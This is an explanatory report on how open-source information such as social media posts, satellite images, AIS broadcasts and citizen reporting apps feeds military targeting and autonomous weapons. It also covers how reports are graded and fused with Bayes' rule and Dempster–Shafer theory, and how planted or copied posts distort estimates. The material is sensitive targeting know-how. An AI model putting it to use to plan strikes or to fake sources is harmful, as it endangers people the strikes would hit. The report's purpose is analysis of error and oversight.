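# Open-source intelligence in autonomous weapons: how sources are combined, how they mislead, and what oversight can catch

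## What these weapons are and where their information comes from

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence that analysts draw from publicly or commercially available information, such as social media posts, news footage, commercial satellite images and the positions that ships broadcast by radio. Armed forces have collected it for generations. Software now combines it with secret intelligence to find targets, and some of the weapons that attack those targets can do so without a person choosing exactly what to hit. A picture that a soldier posts from a barracks can therefore eventually become a reason to strike the barracks, and so can a picture that is fake or three weeks old.

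### The weapons and the software

A loitering munition is an armed drone that waits over an area and then dives on a target. Its warhead is built in, so the attack destroys it, whereas larger armed drones fire missiles and fly home. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) lists 24 models and reports that at least 16 states had acquired one or more of them. The oldest kind, built to destroy radars, can weigh over 100 kilograms, but infantry units now use much smaller ones in place of mortars or grenades. Much of the appeal of a loitering munition is that soldiers can launch it before they know exactly where or when it will strike.

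An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The term describes how people and machine divide the work, so it can apply to many types of weapon. Some loitering munitions qualify, but manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as needing an operator's approval before each strike. An autonomous weapon does not have to use artificial intelligence. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that some classifications even include landmines.

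A decision support system is software that gives people information or recommendations for a targeting decision but does not itself apply force. It might flag a vehicle in drone video, forecast troop movements, or nominate a target. In a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun call the risks of these systems indirect, since a wrong output does harm only when somebody acts on it.

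### One drone on both sides of the line

The Israeli Harpy is hard to place in these categories. Israel Aerospace Industries developed it in the 1980s and 1990s to attack air defence radars. The crew programs a route to a loitering area, where the Harpy circles and scans for radar emissions. It compares the signals it detects with a stored library of hostile signatures and, if one matches, dives at the radar without an operator's approval. If the radar switches off, the Harpy can break off the attack and resume circling. The manufacturer advertises a flight time of nine hours. The crew decides to destroy enemy radars in a certain area during a certain period, but the Harpy selects which radar to attack.

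In the early 2000s the Harpy also gained a datalink that lets an operator designate a target remotely. When an operator uses the link to pick a particular radar, the operator, rather than the Harpy, selects the target, but the airframe and warhead are the same. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A related weapon, the Harop, also has cameras, so its operator can choose the target on live video and call off the dive.

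Outsiders can rarely tell in which mode a crew used such a weapon. Bode and Watts could not verify whether or when anyone had flown the Harpy or the Harop in autonomous or manual mode. This gap is serious because the mode determines whether a human looked at the target at all.

Blanchard and Bruun make the same point with the Patriot, an American air defence missile system. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected and selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages by itself. They conclude that the category a weapon falls into depends more on configuration, rules of engagement and command than on the machine's built-in properties.

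The United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has leaned towards defining these weapons by capability instead. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that later versions replaced, covered any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person had set the parameters of the target. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to United Nations transcripts. Shortly before, its chair said that the wording is based on what a system can do, and that the group had declined to define a system by its purpose or primary function, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

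That seems to cover the Harpy however its crew flies it. But a June 2026 draft also excluded systems when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. The chair explained that a particular formation personnel have identified themselves counts as their choice, but a category within which the system finds its own targets does not. By that test, personnel choose the target when they pick out a particular radar, but not when they send the weapon after any hostile radar in a valley. It is open to argument whether this excludes a Harpy with a datalink when its operator picks every target. How the weapon was actually used is the better guide for tracing bad information to a strike, because it shows whether a person stood between the information and the explosion.

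### From intelligence to target

Information about targets comes in four broad kinds:

- Images from satellites, aircraft and drones show what is on the ground.
- Intercepted signals, such as radio traffic, phone calls and radar emissions, give away who is transmitting and from where.
- Human reports come from people, among them agents, scouts, prisoners and local residents.
- Open sources are whatever the public can see or a customer can buy.

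The kinds overlap, and a satellite picture from a commercial supplier belongs to the first and the last at once.

Armed forces turn this material into attacks through a routine known as the targeting cycle. National versions differ. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published ones into four phases:

1. Commanders set the overall goals of the targeting effort.
2. Staff identify targets, draw up target lists and choose suitable means of attack.
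3. Forces carry out the mission: they find the person or object and attack it.
4. Staff assess how effective the attack was.

In practice, the phases loop back on one another and sometimes overlap. Autonomous weapons operate only in mission execution. Decision support software can be used in any phase, although Blanchard and Bruun regard its use for setting goals as more of an aspiration so far.

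*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes the steps NATO follows before a planned attack. Staff first locate and describe a candidate target and assess how much it matters to the enemy. Reviewers then check whether the intelligence is accurate and current and whether its sources are credible. There is also a legal review of the target. Targets that pass go forward for ranking and approval, while others go on a restricted list or a no-strike list. The crew must still positively identify an approved target before engaging it.

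When targets appear too late for this slower process, staff apply the same criteria more quickly and less formally. According to American doctrine, they may know these targets in less detail when they attack. A new post showing a moving convoy would most likely enter this faster process, where staff have the least time to check who posted it.

### The upstream stage and the onboard stage

The upstream stage of this process is everything that happens to information before a target or a search area reaches the weapon. The onboard stage is what the weapon senses and decides on its own after launch. With the Harpy, people choose the loitering area and fill the library of radar signatures during the upstream stage. During the onboard stage, the weapon listens for radar signals, matches them against the library and dives.

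Sari considers a weapon that runs the whole selection process itself, from discovering a candidate to validating it and confirming its identity, and calls this unrealistic at present. The weapon would need nearly as much computing power as an intelligence fusion cell (the team at a headquarters that combines reports from many sources), plus live access to the wider intelligence picture. It would also have to judge how far to trust a source, which Sari thinks current machine learning cannot do reliably. Even headquarters, which have more computing power, data and time than any drone, have not automated the full sequence. This assessment reflects the technology of August 2026, and the first two limits, on computing power and connectivity, could ease. For now, Sari expects deployed weapons to handle only the last steps, such as comparing an object with a stored profile.

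People often cite a case from Libya as a counterexample. According to a UN panel of experts, forces there used the Turkish Kargu-2 loitering munition against retreating troops in March 2020, and the panel credited it with a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari answers that even if the account is right, it does not show that the drone developed, checked and validated its own targets, which is a much bigger task than finding something that fits a profile.

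The *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. The bus may be a lawful target while it carries the soldiers, but not afterwards. Unless something visible has changed, a drone's camera can't distinguish the two cases. That takes upstream information about how people are using the bus, which goes out of date. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because the type of object is then a much better guide to whether it is a lawful target.

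### Where open sources enter

The published evidence indicates that open sources are used in intelligence work, before a weapon is used. King (2024), in *Digital Targeting*, argues that scholars have paid too much attention to autonomous weapons and drone swarms, because armed forces have used AI mainly to process data. Official strategies from the United States and Britain also place more emphasis on data and intelligence than on robots.

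King supports this with two cases of unequal strength. In Liverpool in 2020, the British Army combined health records, population figures and waste-water samples to decide where to put COVID testing sites. This case is well documented, but it involved no combat and no enemy planting decoys. The other case is American support for Ukraine in 2022, a largely classified process that King has to reconstruct from interviews and press reports. In one of those reports, the journalist David Ignatius described a system that combined sources ranging from commercial satellite imagery to highly secret intelligence. Its users then passed enemy locations to Ukrainian commanders. The public and secret material was combined at a command post, well before any weapon was in the air.

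The clearest example is a strike on a barracks on 31 December 2022. Ukraine claimed to have killed 600 Russian recruits, while Russia admitted about 80 deaths. King attributes the strike to pictures that Russian soldiers had posted on social media, and adds that American software monitoring open-source traffic "seems to have" identified the images and recommended the attack. King cites no source for the software's role, so it is plausible but not established. If the account is right, the posts helped to put the building on a target list, and the weapon needed only the building's location.

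King's larger claim has held up reasonably well. Two years later, Sari still finds that most systems that automate target selection are decision support software. Autonomous weapons remain a concern, though, because the same processed data can be used to choose where they search for targets.

None of the sources consulted describes a weapon that reads AIS, social media or any other open-source feed for itself in flight. The Automatic Identification System (AIS), the open radio broadcast in which ships state their identity and position, is the obvious candidate. A drone could in principle pick it up with a suitable receiver and no internet connection. Bode and Watts list five hardware components common to the munitions in their catalogue: launch systems, satellite navigation, ground control stations, sensors and warheads. The sensors they describe are mostly cameras and radio-frequency seekers.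 Satellite navigation relies on an outside broadcast, but it gives the drone its own position and contains nothing about a target. A weapon that reads open-source feeds in flight could still exist, because manufacturers and armed forces publish few technical details and could easily leave out an extra receiver.

On present evidence, open sources reach these weapons indirectly, by three routes. The most direct is the target list, as in the barracks strike. A weapon that only flies to coordinates cannot detect that the building there is the wrong one.

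Open-source information can also reach the weapon through the choice of search area. Suppose analysts buy a satellite picture that shows radar vehicles near a town, and staff draw a Harpy's loitering area around the spot. If the vehicles left last week, the Harpy may find nothing and do no harm, or it may find another emitter that matches its library. The Harpy can't check whether the picture is out of date, because it receives only an instruction about where to look.

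The last route, training data, is inferred rather than documented. Bode and Watts note that machine learning needs large amounts of accurate training data, that armed forces find such data hard to obtain, and that the resulting systems may work reliably only in surroundings like those they learned from. Public photographs and videos of military vehicles are plentiful, so developers have an obvious motive to use them. No source consulted documents that the makers of a fielded weapon have trained it on such images. If they have, a mislabelled picture could affect what a drone recognises years after somebody posted it, and analysts would not find the mistake by checking the day's intelligence.

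## What open-source feeds contain and how they are turned into reports

An open-source feed is a continuing public or commercial stream of data. Before analysts rely on one, they need to know what it can show, how old the data are, who can add to it and what it leaves out. Feeds differ most in who can add to them. Anyone with a phone can post a video, but only a few companies and governments can photograph a base from orbit.

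### Social media and phone data

Social media posts can show things that satellites cannot, such as unit badges, faces and the inside of a building. The material may be minutes old, or years old with a new caption. Anyone can post, including an enemy who wants to mislead analysts. Disciplined units post nothing, and neither do people without a network connection, so an area with few posts may still contain many troops.

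People also give away their location without meaning to. In 2018 a public activity map from the fitness app Strava made it possible to follow American troops' movements in Iraq and Syria. Militarnyi's *Iran Used Social Media Data and Russian Satellite Imagery* (2026) reports that service members in the Middle East were still revealing their bases through Strava during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. Many other phone apps collect location data for advertisers, and brokers sell it. American military officials have received reports of adversaries using such data to target deployed troops, according to Satter's *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* (Reuters, 2026).

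### Commercial satellite images

A satellite image shows buildings, vehicles, craters and changes since the last image, but not who is inside a building. Ordinary cameras need daylight and clear skies, but radar satellites work at night and through cloud. The Finnish company Iceye has announced a radar satellite designed to show detail as fine as 11 centimetres (Jewett, 2026, *Iceye’s Fifth Generation SAR Satellite Built for 11cm Resolution*).

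Ukrainian drone operators now get images from the American company Vantor on their tablets and phones in about 15 minutes, down from hours or days, according to InternetUA's *Україна скоротила час ударів по цілях на 90%* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Vantor's software also compares new images with old ones and marks changes and possible targets. In November 2026 the company said it had demonstrated delivery within seven minutes of a request, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Украина сможет получать спутниковые снимки ситуации на фронте вдвое быстрее* (2026).

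A satellite company or a government can withhold real images, though few outsiders can add false ones to the company's archive. In 2026 Planet Labs told customers that it was restricting images of the Middle East at the US government's request. Vantor had already imposed limits, which it attributed to its own policies. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reports that the limits also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, and that Planet Labs later restored some access. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, doubted that the limits worked, because Chinese and other suppliers quickly offered images of the same places.

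The European Union's Copernicus programme normally publishes its images free of charge within hours. In July 2026 it began holding back images of parts of the Middle East for 24 hours, according to InternetUA's *ЄС відклав оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через запит США* (2026). The delay matters little for counting destroyed hangars, but it makes the images nearly useless for finding a truck, which may have moved by then.

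Withholding images can also make people depend on whoever still publishes them. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, reports that the Washington Post counted at least 228 damaged structures and pieces of equipment at American sites. Its reporters used 128 satellite images released by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against Copernicus images. The images were reliable enough to use, but Iran had chosen which ones to release.

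### Ship and aircraft broadcasts

Large merchant ships on international voyages must carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder. A ship under way transmits its identity, position, course and speed every few seconds. Tracking websites and data companies collect these signals through shore stations and satellites. The position normally comes from satellite navigation. The crew types in other details, such as the destination, and these are often out of date.

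Many aircraft broadcast in a similar way through ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), which gives their identity, position and altitude about every second. Neither system requires senders to prove their identity, so someone with a transmitter can create a false track. Crews can also switch the equipment off, and those on warships and military aircraft often do, so these feeds show civilian traffic much better than military traffic. This makes them useful for ruling out targets, provided nobody treats a missing signal as proof of hostile intent.

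### Citizens' reporting apps

Civilians in Ukraine report Russian troops and equipment through eVorog ("e-Enemy"), a government chatbot on the messaging service Telegram. According to The Economist, the chatbot asks users what they saw, where and when. It confirms their identity through Diia, the government app that stores Ukrainians' official documents, and takes the location from the phone's satellite navigation.

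Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, presented the identity check as protection against Russian fakes in Rubryka's *‘YeVoroh’ chatbot proves effective as Ukrainians report hundreds of hostile activities weekly* (2025). The check makes mass fakery harder because each false report would need a real Ukrainian's account. But it establishes only who sent the report, not whether the sender can tell a tank from a self-propelled gun. The phone's position shows where the witness stood, which may be a kilometre from the tank. Witnesses can also be honestly mistaken or send reports under duress. The Economist considers it crucial to match reports with other sources, because an attack could otherwise hit an empty site or one that civilians occupy.

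Fedorov said the chatbot had received more than 660,000 reports over three years of full-scale war, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainians actively helping Army via enemy spotting chatbot*. That is an average of over 4,000 a week, but by March 2025 it was receiving only hundreds a week. Official figures are imprecise about what is being counted. Ukrinform's *Public intelligence* gives 674,000 as the number of civilians who had used the chatbot, which is suspiciously close to the number of reports. Ukrinform also reported that Ukrainians used the chatbot to send over 2,000 tips about suspected collaborators in a single month, and that officials said they verified each tip before passing it to the security service.

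Coverage depends on where people willing to send reports live and whether they can safely use a phone. Sending a report is most dangerous just behind enemy lines, where an army needs reports most.

### Cameras, maps and registers

Public cameras, such as traffic cameras and harbour webcams, give a live view of one fixed place. They help establish when something passed, but they show nothing outside the frame, and whoever controls the camera can turn it, switch it off or replace the picture.

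Analysts can use online maps to learn what a building is for, which is hard to see from above. *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran* (Vandermeersch, 2026), an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, examined four American bases that Iran had attacked. Google Maps had dozens of labels for buildings on these bases, including headquarters, accommodation, gyms and fuel points. At Camp Buehring in Kuwait, users had also left reviews and photographs, and the reviews showed when the gym was busiest. Much of this information comes from the public, who rarely correct a label after a building gets a new owner.

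Land and company registers show who owns a building or a ship and sometimes its official use. Officials control the entries, which makes them harder for outsiders to fake than a map label. But an entry changes only when somebody files an update, so an old one can remain for years after a building's use has changed.

### Following one post

Suppose a resident of an occupied village posts a short video with the caption "tanks next to the school this morning". The first step is collection, in which software that monitors certain accounts, places or words saves the video with the account name and the time of posting. The video may have been filmed long before it was posted.

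Next, an analyst or a program extracts a claim, such as that three tanks were parked beside the school this morning. This claim is already simpler than the post, because the caption said "tanks" but the video may show only three tracked vehicles under netting. A careful report describes the video separately from the caption.

Then the analyst works out where the video was filmed by matching features in it with maps and satellite images. Vandermeersch used this method on a photograph of soldiers in front of a building at Camp Buehring. The flagpoles and layout matched the building that Google Maps labelled as the headquarters, which confirmed the label. Working out when a video was filmed is usually harder. Shadows may show the hour and foliage may show the season, but neither gives the date. Satellite images can narrow it down if, for example, they show that the vehicles were absent on Monday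 and present on Wednesday.

Baydoun points out in *Geolocating White Phosphorus Plumes with Open Source Tools* that by the time people see a war photograph, others have probably screenshotted, re-uploaded and forwarded it many times. A screenshot is a new file with a new creation time, and each person who forwards it can write a new caption. Analysts therefore group the copies and look for the earliest one, so that they don't mistake ten reposts of the village video for accounts from ten witnesses.

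### Grading the report

NATO armed forces grade a report with a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. The British Admiralty's intelligence division developed the system during the Second World War, and people still call it the Admiralty code. *Admiralty Scale*, a reference page for software developers, lists the grades:

| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
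|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends on the source's past reporting. A source without any must get an F, which doesn't mean it is untrustworthy, as *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) explains. A 6 also reflects missing evidence: the officer has no basis for judging the content, according to *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024). Software that ranks the grades from best to worst would therefore wrongly treat F and 6 as the worst.

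If the village video comes from a new account and nobody has other information about the school, it starts as F6. A satellite image from the same morning that shows three vehicles of the right size in the same spot might improve the number to 2, or even 1. The letter would stay at F, or change only slowly, because one good report is not much of a record. The letter is particularly hard to assign on social media because it is supposed to describe a source, but analysts see only an account, and an account with a good record can change hands.

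Officers are supposed to choose the letter and the number separately, but they often don't. Baker and colleagues found in 1968 that graders mostly picked matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. Irwin and Mandel suggested in 2019 that B2 is popular because it makes a report sound valuable without making the officer sound gullible.

Readers also interpret the grades inconsistently. In an experiment Samet published in 1975, US Army captains used reports with different grades to judge which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. They also gave a probability for each grade, and in about a third of cases these probabilities were inconsistent with their judgments about the camps. In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025), only 62% of the 74 intelligence analysts tested said they knew the scales.

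The code also doesn't record how old a report is. If other sources confirm that tanks stood beside the school on Monday, the report will still be rated 1 on Friday, even if the tanks have gone.

### Strikes that public information may have helped

It is hard to prove that a public post led to a particular strike, because attackers keep their reasons secret and the side they hit has to guess. In the best-known example, the barracks strike of December 2022, King attributes the strike to soldiers' pictures, but Russia's defence ministry blamed their use of mobile phones, which is equally consistent with intercepted signals. Pictures and signals could both have contributed.

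The evidence for eVorog is a claim by Ukraine's patrol police that its real-time reports had helped defenders "annihilate a large number of occupiers", according to Ukrinform's *More than 200,000 Ukrainians join chatbot to spot enemy forces*. The police named no strike, and they had an interest in encouraging more reports. It would be surprising if none of the hundreds of thousands of reports had helped, but it isn't possible to trace any single one to a strike.

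Much more has been reported about Iran's attacks on American bases in 2026, although most of it is still allegation. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation relayed by Militarnyi, security experts and US military personnel said Iranian specialists mapped daily routines at the bases from social media, fitness apps and advertisements, then combined the results with satellite images that probably came from Russia. Iran attacked 26 American military sites in the first six months of the war, as well as hotels where American personnel were staying.

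US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has acknowledged less. In April it accepted that adversaries might be using commercial location data to track or target its personnel. But in July an American official told the Financial Times there was no evidence that data tracking had played a significant role in attacks, according to Iran International's *US personnel faced phone-tracking campaign during Iran war* (2026). The official was talking about phone tracking, so this doesn't rule out a role for posts or maps.

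The Bellingcat investigation offers at most suggestive evidence that map labels helped Iran. The headquarters and the gym at Camp Buehring were labelled on Google Maps, and Iran destroyed both. Experts told Vandermeersch that such information could have helped Iran, but cautioned that Iran had other intelligence. A fair test would compare how many labelled and unlabelled buildings Iran hit. Without that comparison, the overlap could be because large, important buildings are more likely to be both labelled and attacked.

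In a letter to troops on 28 July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, warned that their videos and the news reports based on them showed Iran whether its strikes had hit. One video, shot with camera glasses and posted on Instagram, showed where a service member had taken shelter during an attack. Cooper argued that without this information Iran would struggle to tell a hit from a near miss, and that detailed reports could prompt a second, worse attack. The letter appears in The Jerusalem Post's *US commander warns troops online videos help Iran target American bases*.

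This use belongs to the last phase of the targeting cycle, when staff assess the damage. The reasoning is plausible, but the published parts of the letter include no example of a video causing a follow-up strike. The American government had another reason to discourage such footage. Early in the war, as Militarnyi notes, satellite images had shown more damage to American bases than the Trump administration had publicly acknowledged.

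The bases were large and had been in the same places for years, so Iran didn't need social media to find them. If the posts mattered, they probably helped Iran choose which building to hit and at what hour.

### Whether open sources supply targets or context

CPM Defence Network's *Drohnen und Open Source Intelligence* (2026), a German trade article from 1 December, argues that open sources mainly supply comparison, context and validation, while the drone's own data remain primary. In its example, a team studies the area in free satellite images, maps and geographical data before take-off. The drone then takes close-up images. During and after the flight, analysts match these to coordinates, compare them with open reference material and update their picture of the situation.

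This order of trust is sensible for reconnaissance because the team knows when and where its own drone took a picture, but rarely knows this about a stranger's video. But the description starts after somebody has decided where to fly. A chatbot report, or a satellite image in which software has marked a new vehicle, can be the reason for sending the drone. In King's account of the barracks strike, the posts provided the lead.

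Drone video of the barracks would have confirmed that the building existed, but perhaps not that it was full of soldiers. If the claim about the soldiers comes only from a post, that post is the main evidence for the strike, even if an analyst calls it something else.

### From a report to a point on a map

Maven, the American military's targeting software, merges many streams of data into one map. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* reports that Maven can take in phone locations and social media posts as well as satellite images. The map outlines possible targets in yellow, and uses blue for friendly troops and places that forces must not hit, such as schools and hospitals.

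It is unclear how much social media contributes to the yellow outlines. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* also lists social media posts among the inputs. In December 2025 the public affairs office of a US Army command connected Maven to Dataminr First Alert, a service that sends real-time news alerts, but it did so for information operations, not to find targets.

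Turning a report into an outline on a map can remove a lot of information. The easiest to lose is how uncertain the report was, because a building either has a yellow outline or it doesn't. If the map shows only the outline, an F6 report from a stranger looks the same as a B1 report that several sources support.

The date of the observation can also be lost. A vehicle moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in the 15 minutes that a Vantor image takes to arrive, so even a very recent point can be wrong. For a parked vehicle, a point from yesterday may still be right. To judge this, the user needs to know the type of target and when it was observed. If the software instead shows when the report entered the system, a three-week-old video that somebody reposted this morning will look new.

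Losing the origin causes a subtler error. Suppose the village video produces one point on the map through a social media search and another through a local news story that used the same footage. Without the origin, a user would see two reports in agreement, and the duplicate that the analysts removed would be back on the map.

All of this is technically avoidable. *Admiralty Scale* includes a machine-readable version of the grades, so software can store them with the data and display them to users. Developers can do the same for the observation time and a link to the original post. Keeping this information each time a report moves to another system or headquarters is harder, because a single export that contains only coordinates is enough to lose it.

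## How separate reports are combined into one estimate

Fusion means combining reports from several sources into one estimate of what is at a location. Suppose a social media account posts that soldiers are sleeping in a former college, a satellite image shows fresh vehicle tracks in the yard, and a listening post picks up radio traffic nearby. Each report proves little alone. An analyst can weigh them by judgment, but software needs a rule, and the rule's assumptions can change the estimate from "probably civilian" to "almost certainly military" even when the reports stay the same.

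### Low, intermediate and high levels

*Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) sorts fusion methods by the stage at which they combine sources. Low-level fusion combines raw data before any model analyzes it. For example, software might lay a radar image over a photograph of the same yard and search the combined image for vehicles. Intermediate-level fusion first extracts features from each source, such as an object's length, heat and speed, and feeds them into one model. High-level fusion draws a separate conclusion from each source, such as "truck" or "no truck", and then combines the conclusions.

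Low-level fusion preserves more detail. A faint shape in the photograph and a faint echo on the radar may each be too weak to report, so high-level fusion would miss the truck, while low-level fusion could still combine the two traces. But the raw data must line up in place and time, and a Telegram message can't be matched to a radar image pixel by pixel. Posts and witness reports are therefore usually added later, after a person or a program has turned them into a claim. Any mistake in that step is already in the claim when fusion begins.

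### Whether two reports concern the same object

Before software combines two reports, it has to decide whether they describe the same thing. Engineers call this data association. The usual first test compares the distance between the reported positions with the uncertainty in each position.

Suppose a post places a truck 300 metres from one in a satellite image. If the post's position has a typical error of 200 metres and the image's has one of 50 metres, the difference between the two positions has a typical error of about 206 metres (the square root of 200² + 50²). A 300-metre gap is unremarkable with an error that large, so the reports may well concern the same truck. If an analyst has located the post to within about 20 metres, the typical error of the difference falls to about 54 metres, and the reports almost certainly refer to different places.

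Passing this test shows only that a match is possible. In a column of ten similar trucks, one report may fit several of them. If half an hour has passed between reports, a truck on a good road could be anywhere in the district, and nearly every truck there will fit. More careful methods match whole groups of reports at once, or keep several possible matchings open until later reports show which is correct. Ships are easier to match because an AIS message includes an identity number, although a false number will attach the report to the wrong ship.

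When software fails to match two reports of the same truck, the map shows two trucks. The software can also wrongly merge reports of two different objects into one, which then appears better supported than it is. For buildings, this second mistake is more dangerous. For example, a witness may have seen soldiers enter a building on School Street, and the software may match that report to an online map's coordinates for the school across the road. The merged record then combines a genuine sighting with precise coordinates for a different building.

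### Bayes' rule and the building

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A report's likelihood ratio is the probability that it would appear if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would appear if the claim were false. A report that is equally likely to appear either way has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the estimate, however vivid it is.

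Take the question of whether a particular building is in military use. Suppose analysts start at 20%, perhaps because armed forces use about one in five similar buildings in the area. The odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. Then three reports of soldiers in the building arrive. Each had a probability of 0.8 of appearing if the building is in military use and 0.2 if it isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. If the reports are independent, the analysts multiply:

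1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16

Odds of 16 to 1 are a probability of 16/17, or 94%.

Reports are independent if, for somebody who already knew whether the building was military, the appearance of one report would give no clue to whether the others would appear. Reports from three residents who each looked out of a different window come close to this. If three accounts copied one post, the second and third reports would follow the first whether or not it was true, so only one factor of 4 belongs in the calculation. The odds become 1 to 1, and the right estimate is 50%.

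Now suppose there is also a 30% chance that an adversary planted the original post, and that a planted post would appear whatever the truth. If the building is in military use, the probability of seeing the post is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86

and if it isn't, the probability is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

A 30% chance that the post is fake lowers the likelihood ratio from 4 to about 1.95, which puts the estimate at about 33%. A single post known to be genuine would have raised it from 20% to 50%, so the chance of fakery removes more than half of the rise. Doubt about whether the post concerns this building or the one next door weakens the evidence in much the same way.

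Posts from several accounts with no visible connection add less evidence than one might expect. If each of three posts had an independent 30% chance of being planted, together they would still raise the estimate to 65%. If there were instead a 30% chance that one adversary had planted all three, and otherwise none were planted, the estimate would be only 35%. An adversary who can plant one post can often plant three, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to coordinated accounts.

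Missing reports should also change the estimate. Suppose the people behind five independent and honest accounts could all have seen the building. Three reported soldiers and two posted nothing. With the same probabilities, each silence divides the odds by 4, so the two silences cancel two of the reports and the estimate is 50%. Software that collects only positive reports would still show 94%. In practice, silence is weaker evidence than this, because a resident may have lost the connection or be afraid to post.

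All these numbers are invented, and in real targeting many of them would be guesses too. The starting figure matters a great deal. If it were 2% instead of 20%, three independent reports would give only 57%. The likelihood ratios are hard to estimate too, because someone has to derive them from grades such as B2 in the Admiralty code. Still, the exercise shows which guesses matter most. If the ratio were 3 or 5 instead of 4, three independent reports would give 87% or 97%. Whether the reports are independent makes a much larger difference, and analysts can often investigate that by looking for the earliest copy.

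### Belief left unassigned

An estimate of 50% can mean that strong evidence on both sides balances out, or that there is no evidence either way. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes the two by using a separate number for "don't know". The statistician Arthur Dempster developed the mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book.

Each report distributes a total of 1 among the possibilities, but it can also leave part of the total unassigned. Suppose one report supports "military" with 0.6 and leaves 0.4 unassigned, while another supports "civilian" with 0.5 and leaves 0.5 unassigned. Dempster's rule multiplies every part of the first report by every part of the second:

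| | Second report: civilian (0.5) | Second report: unassigned (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First report: military (0.6) | contradiction: 0.30 | military: 0.30 |
| First report: unassigned (0.4) | civilian: 0.20 | unassigned: 0.20 |

The rule then discards the contradiction and divides the remaining numbers by 0.70 so that they add up to 1 again. The result is 43% for military, 29% for civilian and 29% unassigned (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). In general form, the support for a possibility A is

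m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs whose overlap is exactly A] ÷ (1 − K)

where m₁ and m₂ are the support in the two reports, B and C are possibilities or groups of possibilities, and K is the total for all contradictory pairs, here 0.30. Support for "military" is therefore at least 43%, and at most 71% if all the unassigned part eventually goes to it. Dempster originally read such figures as lower and upper bounds on a probability, according to Xu, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Make evidence theory probabilistic again*.

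Shafer's *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016) traces simple cases of the rule to George Hooper, an English bishop who wrote about testimony in 1699. Suppose two independent witnesses are each 60% reliable and report the same event. The chance that neither is reliable is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which leaves 84% support for the event. But if the second witness only repeats the first, both have to be reliable, and the support is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. By Hooper's reckoning, a repost is weaker evidence than the original because the reposter may have altered it.

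Shafer notes that John Lowrance's Structured Evidential Argumentation System, which eventually came into wide use in US federal intelligence agencies, applied Dempster's rule to combine analysts' arguments. Analysts entered their judgments on a simple rating scale.

The rule doesn't solve the problem of copied posts. Shafer's book requires the reports to rest on "entirely distinct bodies of evidence", and critics complained that it offered only intuition for deciding when they do. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued that Bayesian theory at least provides tools for checking independence. Shafer replied that Bayesians must also make this judgment before they calculate. His reply is convincing for open sources, because either formula counts three copies of a post as three reports unless somebody has found out that they are copies.

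### Zadeh's example

In 1979 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published an objection to Dempster's rule. In his example, two doctors examine a patient. One assigns 99% to meningitis and 1% to a brain tumour, while the other assigns 99% to concussion and 1% to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, so the rule discards every other combination. The remaining combination has a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which the rule divides by itself so that the total is 1. The combined estimate is therefore 100% for a brain tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

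In the same way, if one analyst is 99% sure that a building is a barracks, another is 99% sure that it is a school, and each gives the remaining 1% to an ammunition depot, the combined estimate gives 100% support to a depot.

The main reply is that the inputs are at fault. The first doctor gave concussion a probability of exactly zero, which no evidence could raise, and the second did the same with meningitis. Xu and colleagues point out that Dempster's rule and Bayes' rule both treat every piece of evidence as fully reliable. If both doctors were right about what they ruled out, the tumour would be the only diagnosis left. Bayes' rule gives the same strange answer when the doctors' figures are used as likelihoods.

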